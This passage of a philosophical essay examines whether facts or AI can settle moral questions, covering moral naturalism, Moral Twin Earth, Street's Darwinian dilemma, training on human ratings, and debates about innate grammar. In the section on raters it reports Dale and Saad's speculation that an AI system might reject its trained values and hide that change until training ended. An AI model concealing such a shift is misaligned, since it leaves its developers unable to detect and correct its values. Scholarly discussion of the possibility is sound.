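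Naturalists can hold that goodness is a natural property without describing that property in other terms. Sturgeon says the property is simply goodness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a coherent and complete reply. Even if it is, it is little help to someone who wants to measure goodness in a laboratory, because it gives them nothing to look for except what they already judge to be good.

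Other philosophers deny that the comparison with water works. *A Defense of the Autonomy of Ethics: Why Value Is Not Like Water* (2020) builds on Moore to argue against naturalism. *Open question argument* (McPherson 2015) says that the most influential defences of Moore concern the role ethical concepts play when people decide what to do. Someone can know that a glass contains H2O without having any view on whether to drink it, but someone who concludes that drinking it would be best has normally answered that question. Naturalists need to explain how a judgment about a natural fact could settle what to do in this way.

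### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked Boyd's theory in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They modelled it on one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". Most people judge that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. So if a visitor from Earth says "this is not water" and a local says "it is", they can both be right.

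Väyrynen explains the moral version in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as people on Earth do, to assess actions and institutions, and they usually act on their verdicts. But suppose the property that regulates the use of "good" on Earth is maximising overall happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is being something one could will as a universal law. A visitor from Earth says it would be good to kill an innocent person to save many others, and a local says it would not. Boyd's theory seems to imply that they are talking about different properties and, as with water, can both be right. Yet it seems obvious that they disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not get their reference in the way "water" does.

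Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, describes this argument as a threat to the possibility of naturalist realism. Naturalist realists hold that the natural facts entail the moral facts. But if the argument works, any naturalist theory that gives moral words definite enough referents implies that moral facts can differ between worlds with the same relevant natural facts.

Väyrynen thinks Boyd can answer the objection, because Boyd's theory includes a condition that critics tend to overlook. For "good" to refer to goodness, at least some people who use the word must be fairly good at finding out what is good. Suppose the two communities continue to reason about morality without bias. If their views converge, they were probably talking about the same property and had different theories of it, so Boyd can agree that the dispute was real. If their views never converge, at least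 one community is failing to get closer to the truth about goodness. Then either "good" plays a different role in each community, or one community began with too many false beliefs, or its methods are not suited to the subject. Väyrynen argues that in each case it is no longer clear that both communities are talking about goodness, and the objection requires this to be clear.

The argument depends heavily on intuitions about an imaginary planet. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that these intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend them against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. But even if Väyrynen's reply succeeds, it is less helpful to anyone hoping to discover moral truths by studying how people use moral words. If the two communities never agree, a record of what each calls "good" will not show which of them, if either, is right. A language model trained on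 one planet's books would learn that planet's usage, so comparing models from the two planets would reveal how they differ but not which one to follow.

### What supervenience leaves open

Most philosophers accept at least one general link between facts and morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second act were exactly like it, down to how the money was taken and spent and what consequences followed, it seems impossible that the first could be wrong and the second right. Philosophers say that the moral *supervenes* on the natural, meaning that two situations can't differ morally without also differing in some natural way.

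The thesis comes in stronger and weaker forms. Weak supervenience requires only that exact duplicates within the same possible world have the same moral status. It allows the right acts to be those that maximise happiness in one world and those that pass Kant's test of universal law in another. Strong supervenience requires that duplicates have the same status even across worlds. If strong supervenience is true, the natural facts determine what ought to be done. This doesn't contradict the barrier theorems, which are about what follows by logic alone.

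Supervenience also doesn't help much in deciding what to do. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept it and still disagree about every difficult case, because it doesn't specify which facts matter. Real cases always differ in some way. For example, a human consists of living cells and an AI system runs on silicon chips. Supervenience is compatible with this difference mattering morally and with it not mattering.

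Supervenience does provide a test of consistency. Anyone who treats two cases differently while believing that they are alike in every other respect is making a mistake. Developers can extend this test to a language model by adding an assumption about which differences are irrelevant. For example, if everyone agrees that the names of the people in a story are irrelevant, and the model's verdict changes when only the names do, developers can tell that the model has made a mistake without knowing which verdict was correct. But a model could pass this test and still give consistently wrong verdicts.

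Supervenience also raises the question of why the moral and the natural go together. Naturalists have an easy answer. If goodness is pleasantness, for example, then two equally pleasant things cannot differ in how good they are. But if moral facts are something over and above natural ones, it is unclear what prevents the two from varying independently. J. L. Mackie argued that such a link would be "queer". Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, revived his challenge, arguing that such links need an explanation and cannot just be basic features of the world. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, finds that non-naturalists have few attractive ways to respond.

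### Sam Harris and the science of wellbeing

Sam Harris, an American writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, made the best-known recent claim that facts can settle moral questions. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010) he argued that science can determine human values. He asks readers to imagine a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. Harris says that if anything is bad, this is, and that every other situation is better. He argues that facts about brains, societies and the rest of nature determine which actions lead away from it. He concludes that moral questions have right and wrong answers, even if nobody can work them out in practice. The landscape of the title has peaks of flourishing and valleys of misery, and Harris accepts that several peaks may be equally high.

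Critics replied that Harris had assumed that wellbeing is what counts. In 2013 he invited readers to refute his book in short essays, which the philosopher Russell Blackford judged. The winner, Ryan Born, argued that science can tell people how to increase wellbeing but not whether they ought to value or maximise it, and that Harris had answered these moral questions before the science started. Harris replied that every science rests on values it cannot prove. Scientists must respect evidence and logical consistency, for example, and no experiment could persuade someone who doesn't. He argued that medicine similarly assumes that health is worth having, and people still consider it a science.

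This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a science must prove all its starting points. But in making it, Harris concedes that he needs a normative premise, and his is more controversial than medicine's. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy. When values do conflict in medicine, as when a patient has to choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, the doctor cannot learn from physiology which to recommend. Many moral disputes are like this. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Many people would think this wrong even if it clearly increased total wellbeing, and scanning all six brains would not show that they were mistaken. The universe of maximum misery does not settle the dispute, because people who think rights or fairness also matter agree that such a universe would be terrible.

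Harris could say that "good" just means "conducive to wellbeing", but then Moore's question arises. He could instead say that goodness turned out to be wellbeing, the way water turned out to be H2O, but he would need evidence for that identity, and agreement about one extreme case is not enough. His approach works much better when people already agree that wellbeing is what matters and disagree about what promotes it. Parents who argue about smacking often both want what is best for their children, and research on its effects could end the argument.

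### What would make a machine's moral answer right?

What AI could contribute depends on what makes a moral answer right. In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz make this point about building an AI that makes moral judgments. They say it is unclear what such projects amount to, and that metaethics should inform them. The table compares five positions.

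| Position | What makes a moral answer right | What AI as evidence could add | What AI as philosopher could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | A natural fact | Data on the natural facts that goodness consists in | Moral theories built and tested like scientific ones |
| Non-naturalist realism | A moral fact that is not part of nature | Little, except on where moral intuitions come from | A priori arguments, as in mathematics |
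| Constructivism | What agents would accept under ideal conditions | Predictions of what people would accept | Reasoning about what the ideal conditions are and what they lead to |
| Expressivism | No independent fact; to call an answer right is to endorse it | Facts about the causes and effects of people's attitudes | Arguments that lead people to revise their attitudes |
| Error theory | Nothing, because all moral claims are false | An explanation of why people believe them | Arguments for or against the theory, and proposals for what to do instead |

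Evidence from AI would matter most if naturalist realism were true. If goodness consisted in meeting certain human needs, a system that modelled societies in great detail could help people find out which policies are good. The hard part would still be establishing that goodness consists in meeting those needs. Analytic naturalists would try to do this by analysing moral concepts. A language model might help, since it has processed more examples of people using moral words than anyone could read.

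Non-naturalists, by contrast, have little use for experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports that their view is reviving after a period when philosophers largely dismissed it. Russ Shafer-Landau, a self-described non-naturalist, thinks that people know moral truths through intuition and reflective equilibrium. The recent results in mathematics therefore give more hope for an artificial philosopher on this view than on any other. However, mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms and on what counts as a proof, whereas moral philosophers start from conflicting intuitions. A machine that takes its intuitions from human text inherits those conflicts. Its intuitions are also open to debunking arguments, according to which a belief is unjustified if its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.

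Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what agents would accept under ideal conditions. John Rawls, for example, asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or untalented. On this view, predicting people's idealised preferences could be a direct way to learn what is right. But choosing which conditions are ideal already takes a normative judgment. Some would require the agents to be well informed, others would require them to be impartial, and these conditions may lead to different principles. Someone also has to decide who the agents are, including whether AI systems are among them.

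Expressivists, who are non-cognitivists, take "lying is wrong" to express disapproval of lying. They can still call some moral views confused or badly informed, and AI could help people find out which of their own views are. It is less clear whether a machine could make moral judgments of its own. If a system has no attitudes, it isn't expressing one when it prints "lying is wrong". The sentence might still convince a reader, but the judgment would be the reader's.

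Error theorists such as Mackie agree with realists that moral claims are meant to describe objective moral facts, but they think there are no such facts. On this view, "lying is wrong" is false in the way that "she is a witch" is false. It doesn't follow that lying is morally permissible, because that is a moral claim too. An error theorist could use AI to investigate how people came to believe in morality, but would reject every answer it gave about what is right. If error theorists are right, people would still have to decide how to treat each other, and AI could help them work out the consequences of their choices.

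These differences also matter when grading a machine's moral answers. LaCroix and Luccioni draw on metaethics to argue against using benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, to measure how ethical an AI system is. A naturalist would want the answer key to record natural facts about the cases, and a constructivist would want what people would accept on reflection. An expressivist would say the score measures how far the system agrees with whoever wrote the key.

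The forum post *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* defends a version of the idea that people could avoid choosing a position by leaving the choice to AI. Suppose that an AI system is *intent-aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what its operators want, and that it is at least as good at metaethics as they are. Then they can tell it to do all the thinking they would otherwise have done. This is a good argument that people don't have to finish metaethics before building such a system, provided they can tell that it is that good. It does not show that the system would find the right answer, since the people it replaces might not have found it either. And if error theory is true, the only right answer to find is that all moral claims are false.

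Dasgupta claims that the ethics of AI is invented, not discovered. Realists of both kinds must reject this if it means that there was no truth about how to treat an AI system until people made one up. Error theorists may find the claim easier to accept. One of them, Mackie, subtitled his main book on ethics (1977) *Inventing Right and Wrong*. Constructivists can accept part of the claim because they think moral truths depend on agents, although people could still be wrong about what they would accept under ideal conditions.

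AI raises questions that earlier moralities never addressed, such as whether it is wrong to delete one of a thousand identical copies of a system. Such questions can have answers that nobody made up, even though their novelty may seem to support the claim that people invent morality. When chemists create a drug, they invent the molecule, but they have to discover what dose is safe. Similarly, a realist can agree that people invent laws about AI and constitutions for it, while insisting that they can discover whether these are good.

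Even if people invent the ethics of AI, some rules could be better than others, just as some traffic rules prevent more collisions than others. An AI system could propose rules and predict their effects, but people would still have to choose what the rules are for. Dasgupta and the realists disagree most clearly about a world where everyone has agreed to let people torment conscious machines for fun. Realists can say that everyone in that world is making a mistake. Someone who thinks this part of ethics is entirely invented can condemn the practice by our current standards, but can't say that the people who invented other standards overlooked a moral fact.

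## Does the gap stop a machine from reasoning about what should be?

Some writers think the is–ought gap prevents machines from making moral judgments at all. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns gets its moral views from data.
2. Data are facts, for example the fact that someone wrote a certain sentence or preferred a certain reply.
3. No "ought" follows from facts alone.
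4. So the machine's moral judgments have no basis.

*Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?* (Boyles, 2024) defends a version of this. A "bottom-up" agent is a machine that acquires moral behaviour through a process such as machine learning or simulated evolution, without being given ethical principles by its designers. Boyles argues that such a machine learns about morality only by collecting facts from its surroundings, so its apparent moral judgments are "absent of good moral grounding, if not empty of any ethical value". He had already argued something similar about machines with programmed principles. Those machines have a model of the world and a utility function that ranks possible states of the world, and he thinks nobody can connect the two without deriving an "ought" from an "is".

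In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) applies the gap to how companies train language models on people's preferences. A rater who prefers one reply to another may be expressing a deep ethical commitment, acting on a whim, going along with others or misunderstanding the options. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri claims that no amount of further data on people's behaviour would resolve the ambiguity. This seems to conflate the problem of knowing the rater's mind with the problem of knowing whether her values are correct. Developers could learn more about whether she acted on a whim by asking her again next week, but that would not show them whether a commitment she really holds is correct. Spizzirri's conclusion is more modest than Boyles's. He objects to fixing a machine's values permanently, and hopes for systems that keep revising them.

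### Causes and premises

The is–ought gap limits what follows from the premises of an argument, but training data are not premises. During training, an optimisation procedure uses the data to adjust a network's weights, and nobody infers "lying is wrong" from "many people have written that lying is wrong". The data cause the model to answer as it does, much as a mother's scolding causes her child to think that hitting is wrong. The child doesn't deduce this from a premise about what her mother said.

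If a language model had a basis only for claims that its data entail, it would have no basis for most of what it gets right. People type plenty of falsehoods, so no number of facts about what they have typed entails that whales are mammals. The same is true of almost any claim that isn't about text.

A trained model can also use normative premises, because people have written many of them down. Suppose a woman asks a model whether to hide her father's diagnosis from him. The model can combine the claim that people are entitled to know about their own health with the fact that he has asked for his results, and conclude that she ought not to hide it. The first premise is already normative, so the argument does not cross the gap. Nor does a machine with a utility function, because its ranking of outcomes is the normative premise. It needs its model of the world only to work out which outcomes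 it can bring about.

The gap does matter when someone argues from the data alone. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025), a speculative paper, suggests that AI could find patterns in people's moral judgments that people have missed. It claims that this respects the gap because the AI would identify the patterns as "emergent structures in normative space" without deducing them from facts. But a pattern in people's judgments is still a fact about people. Concluding that others ought to follow it requires a further premise, and calling the space "normative" does not supply one.

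Boyles could reply that the machine has no justification for its normative premises. He asks why it should choose Confucian ethics over utilitarianism or care ethics. This is a fair question, but it applies to people too. Boyles mentions that supporters of bottom-up machines compare training one to bringing up a child. Children get their values from what they see and hear and from what adults reward, and all of these are facts. If learning from facts leaves a machine's moral judgments without a basis, it does the same to people's. Someone could accept that and become sceptical of all moral judgments, but this would not be an objection to machines in particular.

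People may differ from machines in having feelings. A child who burns her hand may learn that pain is bad in a way that no amount of text could teach. This may well matter, but whether a machine can feel pain is a question about consciousness, and the is–ought gap has no bearing on it.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that current language models do not reason morally, but the argument does not rely on the gap. On this view, moral reasoning includes working out which principles one should live by, and a model that merely predicts the next token of a moral sentence is not doing that. This does not follow, because what developers trained a system to predict does not determine what it can do. Lu allows that a future system could have an ethics of its own, and compares it with AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go. AlphaGo found strategies nobody had taught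 it, and professionals began to study and adopt them. Go players could tell that these strategies were good because AlphaGo won, but no comparable result would show that a machine's new moral principle was good.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A better objection to trusting a machine's moral judgments is that the causes of people's moral beliefs may have no connection with whether those beliefs are true. An argument that there is no such connection is called a debunking argument. People write that whales are mammals partly because whales are mammals. Biologists examined them, and if whales had turned out to be fish, textbooks would call them fish. It is much less clear that people write that lying is wrong because it is wrong.

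*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you no longer have any reason to hold it unless you find other evidence.

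Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that evolution creates a similar problem for moral realists. Her first premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Creatures that took an act's danger to their lives as a reason to do it would have run off cliffs. Creatures that valued their offspring left more descendants. In many cultures people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that one good turn deserves another, as one would expect if selection had shaped their values. Chimpanzees, too, seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

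Street thinks natural selection shaped basic tendencies, which then influenced the judgments people make on reflection. She does not claim that people inherit moral beliefs in their genes. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, males would often feel called upon to kill offspring that were not their own, and human morality would presumably look very different. She admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative and that her conclusion depends on their being roughly right.

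Street argues that realists cannot satisfactorily explain how natural selection relates to the truths about value they believe in. If there is no relation, letting evolution shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A few boats may get there by luck, but most will not, so most of our value judgments would probably be wrong.

Realists might answer that people can correct for evolution's influence by reflecting on their values and rejecting some of them. Street replies that people can only assess a value judgment by relying on other value judgments, together with the non-evaluative facts. If evolution distorted all of people's value judgments, then the ones they rely on when they reflect are distorted too.

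Realists can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, just as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street calls this the *tracking account* and says it must compete with other scientific hypotheses. She prefers the *adaptive link account*. A reflex helps us survive by making us pull our hand away from a hot surface. Similarly, the judgment that we ought to return favours helped our ancestors by getting them to return favours, and people who did so received more help. This explanation works equally well whether or not anyone really ought to return favours, so Street thinks the tracking account adds moral truths that the explanation does not need.

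She concludes that realism is false, not that nothing matters. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, as constructivists believe, it is easy to explain why our attitudes are often right about it.

### When raters take the place of evolution

Suppose a model trained on annotators' rankings, as *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) describes, says it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend. We can explain this answer by saying that many people have written similar things and that annotators approved of replies like it. As with the adaptive link account, we do not need to suppose that breaking the promise really is wrong.

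Unlike the wind and tides, though, raters have moral views. If those views are mostly true, and raters approve of the replies they think are right, then the model's answers will be mostly true too. The connection with moral truth could therefore fail in two ways. Raters may have mistaken moral views, which is the problem Street raises, or they may have good ones but reward something else, such as a reply that sounds confident or flatters them.

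*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) provides some evidence about what happens when a model is rewarded for arguments that seem good. The researchers had a model write competing arguments about moral dilemmas, each from the standpoint of an assigned theory such as utilitarianism. They rewarded it using scores from a judge model, which they had found rated argument quality much as human annotators did. They conclude that training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment, which they measured on separate benchmarks. Such benchmarks can at best show whether a model agrees with the people who wrote the answers. Even so, the experiment suggests that producing arguments people would rate highly is a different skill from reaching the verdicts they would endorse.

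Being able to retrain a model doesn't by itself make its values easier to debunk than a person's. Developers could retrain a model with raters who approve of lying, whereas Street can only imagine humans who evolved like lions. The retrained model would probably end up defending lies. But raters who approved of false sums would also produce a model that got its sums wrong, and this doesn't discredit a model whose raters can add. The case against a model's values depends on whether its actual raters are reliable. We can check this for sums, but moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers to check the raters against.

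Dale and Saad consider what debunking arguments mean for people who want to give AI systems good values. Some of these arguments are global, meaning that they target all moral values. If evolution had left human values hopelessly mistaken, developers could not make a reasonable guess at what values to give a machine. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory would not help, because the judgment that it should do so would also be suspect. Dale and Saad think global arguments are probably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what one believes.

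Local debunking arguments, which target particular values such as the desire for retribution or a preference for one's own species, may be more useful in practice. Suppose people exclude digital minds from moral consideration only because their ancestors had no opportunity to cooperate with such minds. Dale and Saad say this origin could undermine the exclusion. People would then need a better reason to ignore digital minds, although the argument would not prove that these minds matter.

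A capable AI system could also apply these arguments to itself. It would know that its values were chosen partly by humans, who are imperfectly rational products of evolution and often influence each other in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child with a strict religious upbringing who does not pursue her doubts until she reaches a freer environment. An AI system might similarly hide a change in its values until training was over. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the arguments from the training data, because the premises are scattered throughout the data and the system may find them again later.

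They would rather have a system that changes its values too little than too much, provided people can correct it. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral and factual views, which could act only when most or all members agreed. One bad argument would then be less likely to persuade enough members to do something terrible. This is a sensible precaution, but agreement would not show that the members were right, especially if they had all learned from the same human texts.

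It is also unclear what values a system should adopt after debunking the ones it was given. Learning about the pill does not tell you where baobabs grow. If the system distrusts everything its trainers taught it about value, it has nothing left to base a replacement on.

### How far the replies reach

Debunking arguments are controversial, and some realists think Street dismissed tracking too quickly. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts are flawed. If he is right, people's moral views may be fairly reliable, and a model could inherit some of that reliability, but only to the extent that raters rewarded answers for being morally right.

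Other realists start from a moral claim that hardly anyone denies. David Enoch's is that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution led people to value survival, so it led them to value something good, even though selection was not responding to goodness. Similarly, if it is good to help people, and raters approve of replies that help, then training a language model on their approval will tend to push it towards what is good.

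One objection is that this reply is circular, because it assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. The circularity may be acceptable, since people cannot show that their eyes are reliable without at some point using their senses. The bigger problem is that the reply only covers values close to the one it assumes. It might reassure us that survival matters, but it does not help with questions like whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five, where people would most like a machine's help.

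T. M. Scanlon defends a form of realism in which moral truths do not have to play any causal role in our beliefs. On his view, different domains, such as mathematics and morality, have their own standards of truth. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that this avoids Street's original dilemma without appealing to tracking, but argues that Scanlon faces another version of it.

One reply is that reflection can correct for bad influences. This reply matters most to anyone hoping that AI will be a philosopher, because a machine could reflect far more than any person. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking* rejects it, as Street does. That seems right if the machine's starting values are almost entirely wrong, since it would just reach consistent but mistaken conclusions sooner. But if most of the values are roughly right and a few are badly wrong, reflection could find the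 bad ones, because they would conflict with the rest. So how much a machine could achieve by reflecting depends on how good its starting values are, which reflection alone cannot establish.

This worry is weaker for constructivists, who think moral truth depends on what people would accept under ideal conditions. If they are right, human attitudes are at least the right kind of thing to train a model on. But what a rater prefers after a few seconds may differ from what she would accept after careful thought. Dale and Saad add that evolutionary facts can undermine particular moral claims even if constructivism is true. For example, someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief if she reflected with full information, including about how humans evolved. On a constructivist view, those facts would then be evidence that her belief is false.

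It is also hard to state the principle behind debunking arguments. In *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, Bogardus considers several principles that might lead from facts about evolution to a problem for moral realism, and finds most of them false. The principle can't be, for instance, that a belief is justified only if the fact believed helped to cause it, because numbers presumably don't cause anything and people still know that seven is prime. Bogardus thinks one argument survives, and that it threatens only naturalists.

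### Norms of belief

Debunking arguments also rely on an "ought". Someone who learns about the pill ought to stop being confident about baobabs. If evolution or training discredited every normative claim, it would discredit this one too, and learning where a belief came from would be no reason to give it up.

Science relies on similar norms. The claim that a layer of iridium makes it more likely that an asteroid hit the Earth is usually considered descriptive, but the claim that geologists should therefore be more confident of an impact is normative. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, shows that evidence can make something more likely without giving everyone a reason to believe it. If my fingerprints are all over a murder weapon, it is more likely that I am the murderer, but Vladimir Putin has no reason to think so because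 he knows nothing about me or the crime.

No experiment established that people ought to believe what the evidence supports, as Sam Harris pointed out in reply to his critics. A language model that weighs evidence learned this norm from text and training, just as it learned its moral views. So if learning from descriptive data left a machine unable to reason about what people ought to do, it would also leave the machine unable to reason about what they ought to believe.

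Street accepts the comparison and, in a later article, rejects realism about reasons for belief as well. According to the course handout, she suggests that treating evidence as a reason is part of believing something. She imagines a man named Ben who says that there is intelligent life on the moon because the idea amuses him, and who thinks that only amusement counts for or against it. Street says that Ben does not really *believe* this. If she is right, the norm of treating evidence as a reason comes with having beliefs, and nobody needs to discover it as an independent truth.

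The handout objects that Ben could treat evidence as a reason when he considers whether this norm is true, and still conclude that it is false. He would then have a genuine but mistaken belief about the norm. So Street has not shown that people cannot be wrong about it, and realists about reasons for belief can hold that it is true regardless of what anyone thinks.

The comparison is a good answer to people who trust science but dismiss all moral reasoning because no experiment can prove an "ought". It doesn't support any particular moral claim, though, and norms of belief have at least one advantage over moral norms. An engineer who ignores evidence about the strength of steel, or relies on a machine that ignores it, will sooner or later see a bridge collapse, but someone who ignores the claims of justice may live a long and comfortable life without ever noticing a mistake.

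## How can a technical result bear on what should be?

Building a machine that does something shows that it can be done. Learning from the machine how people do the same thing is much harder, and learning what anyone should do about it is harder still. Language models have still not settled the dispute over how children learn grammar, even though that dispute is purely factual.

### Do children need innate grammar?

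To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front and ask "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" A child could instead guess that the first auxiliary verb moves, and ask "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Most sentences that children hear fit both rules. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that sentences which rule out the wrong rule make up less than 0.1 per cent of what adults say to children. Yet by about age five, children get most of these questions right. Chomsky concluded that children are born with constraints specific to language that keep them from considering the wrong rules. Linguists call this the *poverty of the stimulus* argument.

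In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argues that language models undermine strong claims about innateness. The models learned to predict text without being given rules of grammar, and he thinks they came to represent the structure of sentences because this makes the next word easier to predict. When he asked ChatGPT how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, it produced a grammatical story several paragraphs long, and a web search found no match for the text after the opening words.

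Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied to an earlier version of Piantadosi's paper in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. Children hear at most about ten million tokens a year, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, which a child would need 30,000 years to hear. In their view, language models reveal as much about how children learn as aeroplanes do about how birds fly. They add that no learner can acquire every possible rule from limited data, so if a model learned grammar from as little as a child hears, its design must have ruled out many hypotheses in advance. They see this as a form of what Chomsky proposed. That last step goes too far, because Chomsky's constraints are specific to language, and a learner might get by with more general ones, such as a preference for simple rules.

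Yang and colleagues have since trained models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly as many as a child has heard by the age of five. About three quarters of the words were transcribed speech. They removed every sentence that directly showed the right rule for questions or for three other constructions. Then they tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often a model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, beat that on all four constructions after only 10 million words.

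This is weak evidence against the claim that nobody could learn such rules without innate grammar. On questions, the transformers scored 56 per cent after 10 million words and 54 per cent after 50 million. A much simpler model, which only counts sequences of up to five words, scored 61 per cent after 10 million, so beating chance is poor evidence that a model has found the right rule. In an earlier experiment, children aged about four and a half to six scored 80 per cent, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

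Chomsky's defenders also object that language models learn languages no child could. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) mentions a finding that models did not distinguish normal English from English written backwards, and argues that we cannot learn from such models how children acquire language. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) concedes that models struggle when words are in random order, but says their success with some other unnatural languages refutes the idea that they model human language.

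The latest review, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), concludes that language models have neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor shown innate grammar to be necessary. It compared the best child-scale models and found none that consistently reached human level on tests of grammar. Most of the models had also gone through their training text between three and ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) think linguists can learn a great deal from the models, but agree that they do not replace linguistic theories and consider them compatible with both views. Developers could also build Chomsky's view into a model. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) describes a network that first learns which sorts of languages are likely, and so starts out with a version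 of the innate constraints.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) suggests using large language models to test claims about what is necessary or impossible for learning a language. A model that learned as well as a child from the same input, with no grammar built in, would refute the claim that such learning is impossible. It would not show that children learn the same way. If every model so far has failed, that does not prove the claim, because a later model might succeed.

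### Supplying a missing fact

Technical results normally need a bridge premise to support a normative conclusion, even if nobody states it. For example, if linguists proved that children need no innate grammar to learn a language, we would still need a premise about what schools are for to conclude that schools should teach more grammar, or less.

The most familiar way for a result to matter is by telling people something they needed to know in order to apply a principle they already hold:

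1. This AI system can suffer.
2. *Bridge premise:* If something can suffer, people ought to protect it from suffering.
3. So people ought to protect this system from suffering.

Research could establish only the first premise. That could still change a great deal for someone who accepts the second, because a company may be running a million copies of the system. Someone who thinks that only the suffering of living things matters will reject the conclusion even while accepting the research.

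The evidence needed to show that an AI system suffers depends on what "suffer" means. Engineers might show that a system avoids certain internal states, or that a signal inside it drops whenever it fails at a task. This does not yet show suffering, since a thermostat also "avoids" some temperatures. If suffering means a state that feels bad, the researchers have to show that the system feels something. If it means a state that *is* bad for whoever is in it, the first premise already contains a value judgment, and measurement alone cannot establish it.

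The bridge premise is also too simple. Dentists cause suffering, and most people think they are right to. A more realistic premise would require people to protect the system unless they had a good enough reason not to, and then they would have to decide what counts as good enough. For example, the system might suffer while it reads scans for a hospital that has no other way to read them. The researchers may also find only a one in ten chance that it suffers. People who agree completely about how much suffering matters can still disagree about how much to give up to avoid that risk.

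If a result showed that the system can't suffer, the argument would no longer give people a reason to protect it, but it wouldn't follow that they may treat it however they like. Perhaps they ought to respect anything that has goals of its own, or perhaps tormenting lifelike machines makes people crueller to each other. Concluding that the system deserves no protection at all requires a different bridge premise, that *only* things that can suffer deserve it.

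### Showing that something cannot be done

A technical result can also free people from a supposed duty:

1. Nobody can do a certain thing.
2. *Bridge premise:* If someone ought to do something, they can do it ("ought implies can").
3. So nobody ought to do that thing.

Here "nobody ought to do it" means only that nobody has a duty to do it. If a proof shows that something is impossible, someone who accepts the bridge premise can conclude that nobody has a duty to do it.

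Computer science has many proofs that a task is impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. A similar proof shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files. Suppose a law required AI companies to supply a checker that did this and never made a mistake. No company could comply, so if "ought" implies "can", no company ought to. Legislators could still require companies to check the particular programs they sell, which is often possible, or to sell only programs simple enough to check, but the proof doesn't help them choose between these rules.

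The kind of "cannot" also matters. A mathematical proof rules something out permanently. When a company says it cannot make a product safe, it may mean that nobody knows how yet, or that it would be too expensive. Even if the company really cannot make the product safe, and so has no duty to, it may still have a duty not to sell it.

Some philosophers reject "ought implies can" altogether. Suppose Jones owes Smith five dollars by Friday and gambles away all his money on Thursday. If the principle is true, Jones seems to have escaped his duty by behaving badly. Defenders can reply that Jones no longer ought to pay on Friday, but that he was wrong to gamble and ought to pay as soon as he can. This seems right to me about what Smith can reasonably demand, since demanding the money on Friday would get him nothing.

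Progress on AI can also remove an excuse for not doing something. A hospital with no interpreters cannot explain an operation to every patient in her own language, but with good machine translation it can. To conclude that it ought to, we also need the premise that patients ought to understand what is about to happen to them, because being able to do something doesn't make it a duty.

### Showing that principles conflict

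Sometimes people can satisfy each of their principles separately but not all of them together:

1. In the present circumstances, nobody can satisfy all of these principles at once.
2. *Bridge premise:* If nobody can satisfy a set of principles together, they are not all strict requirements.
3. So at least one of these principles is not a strict requirement.

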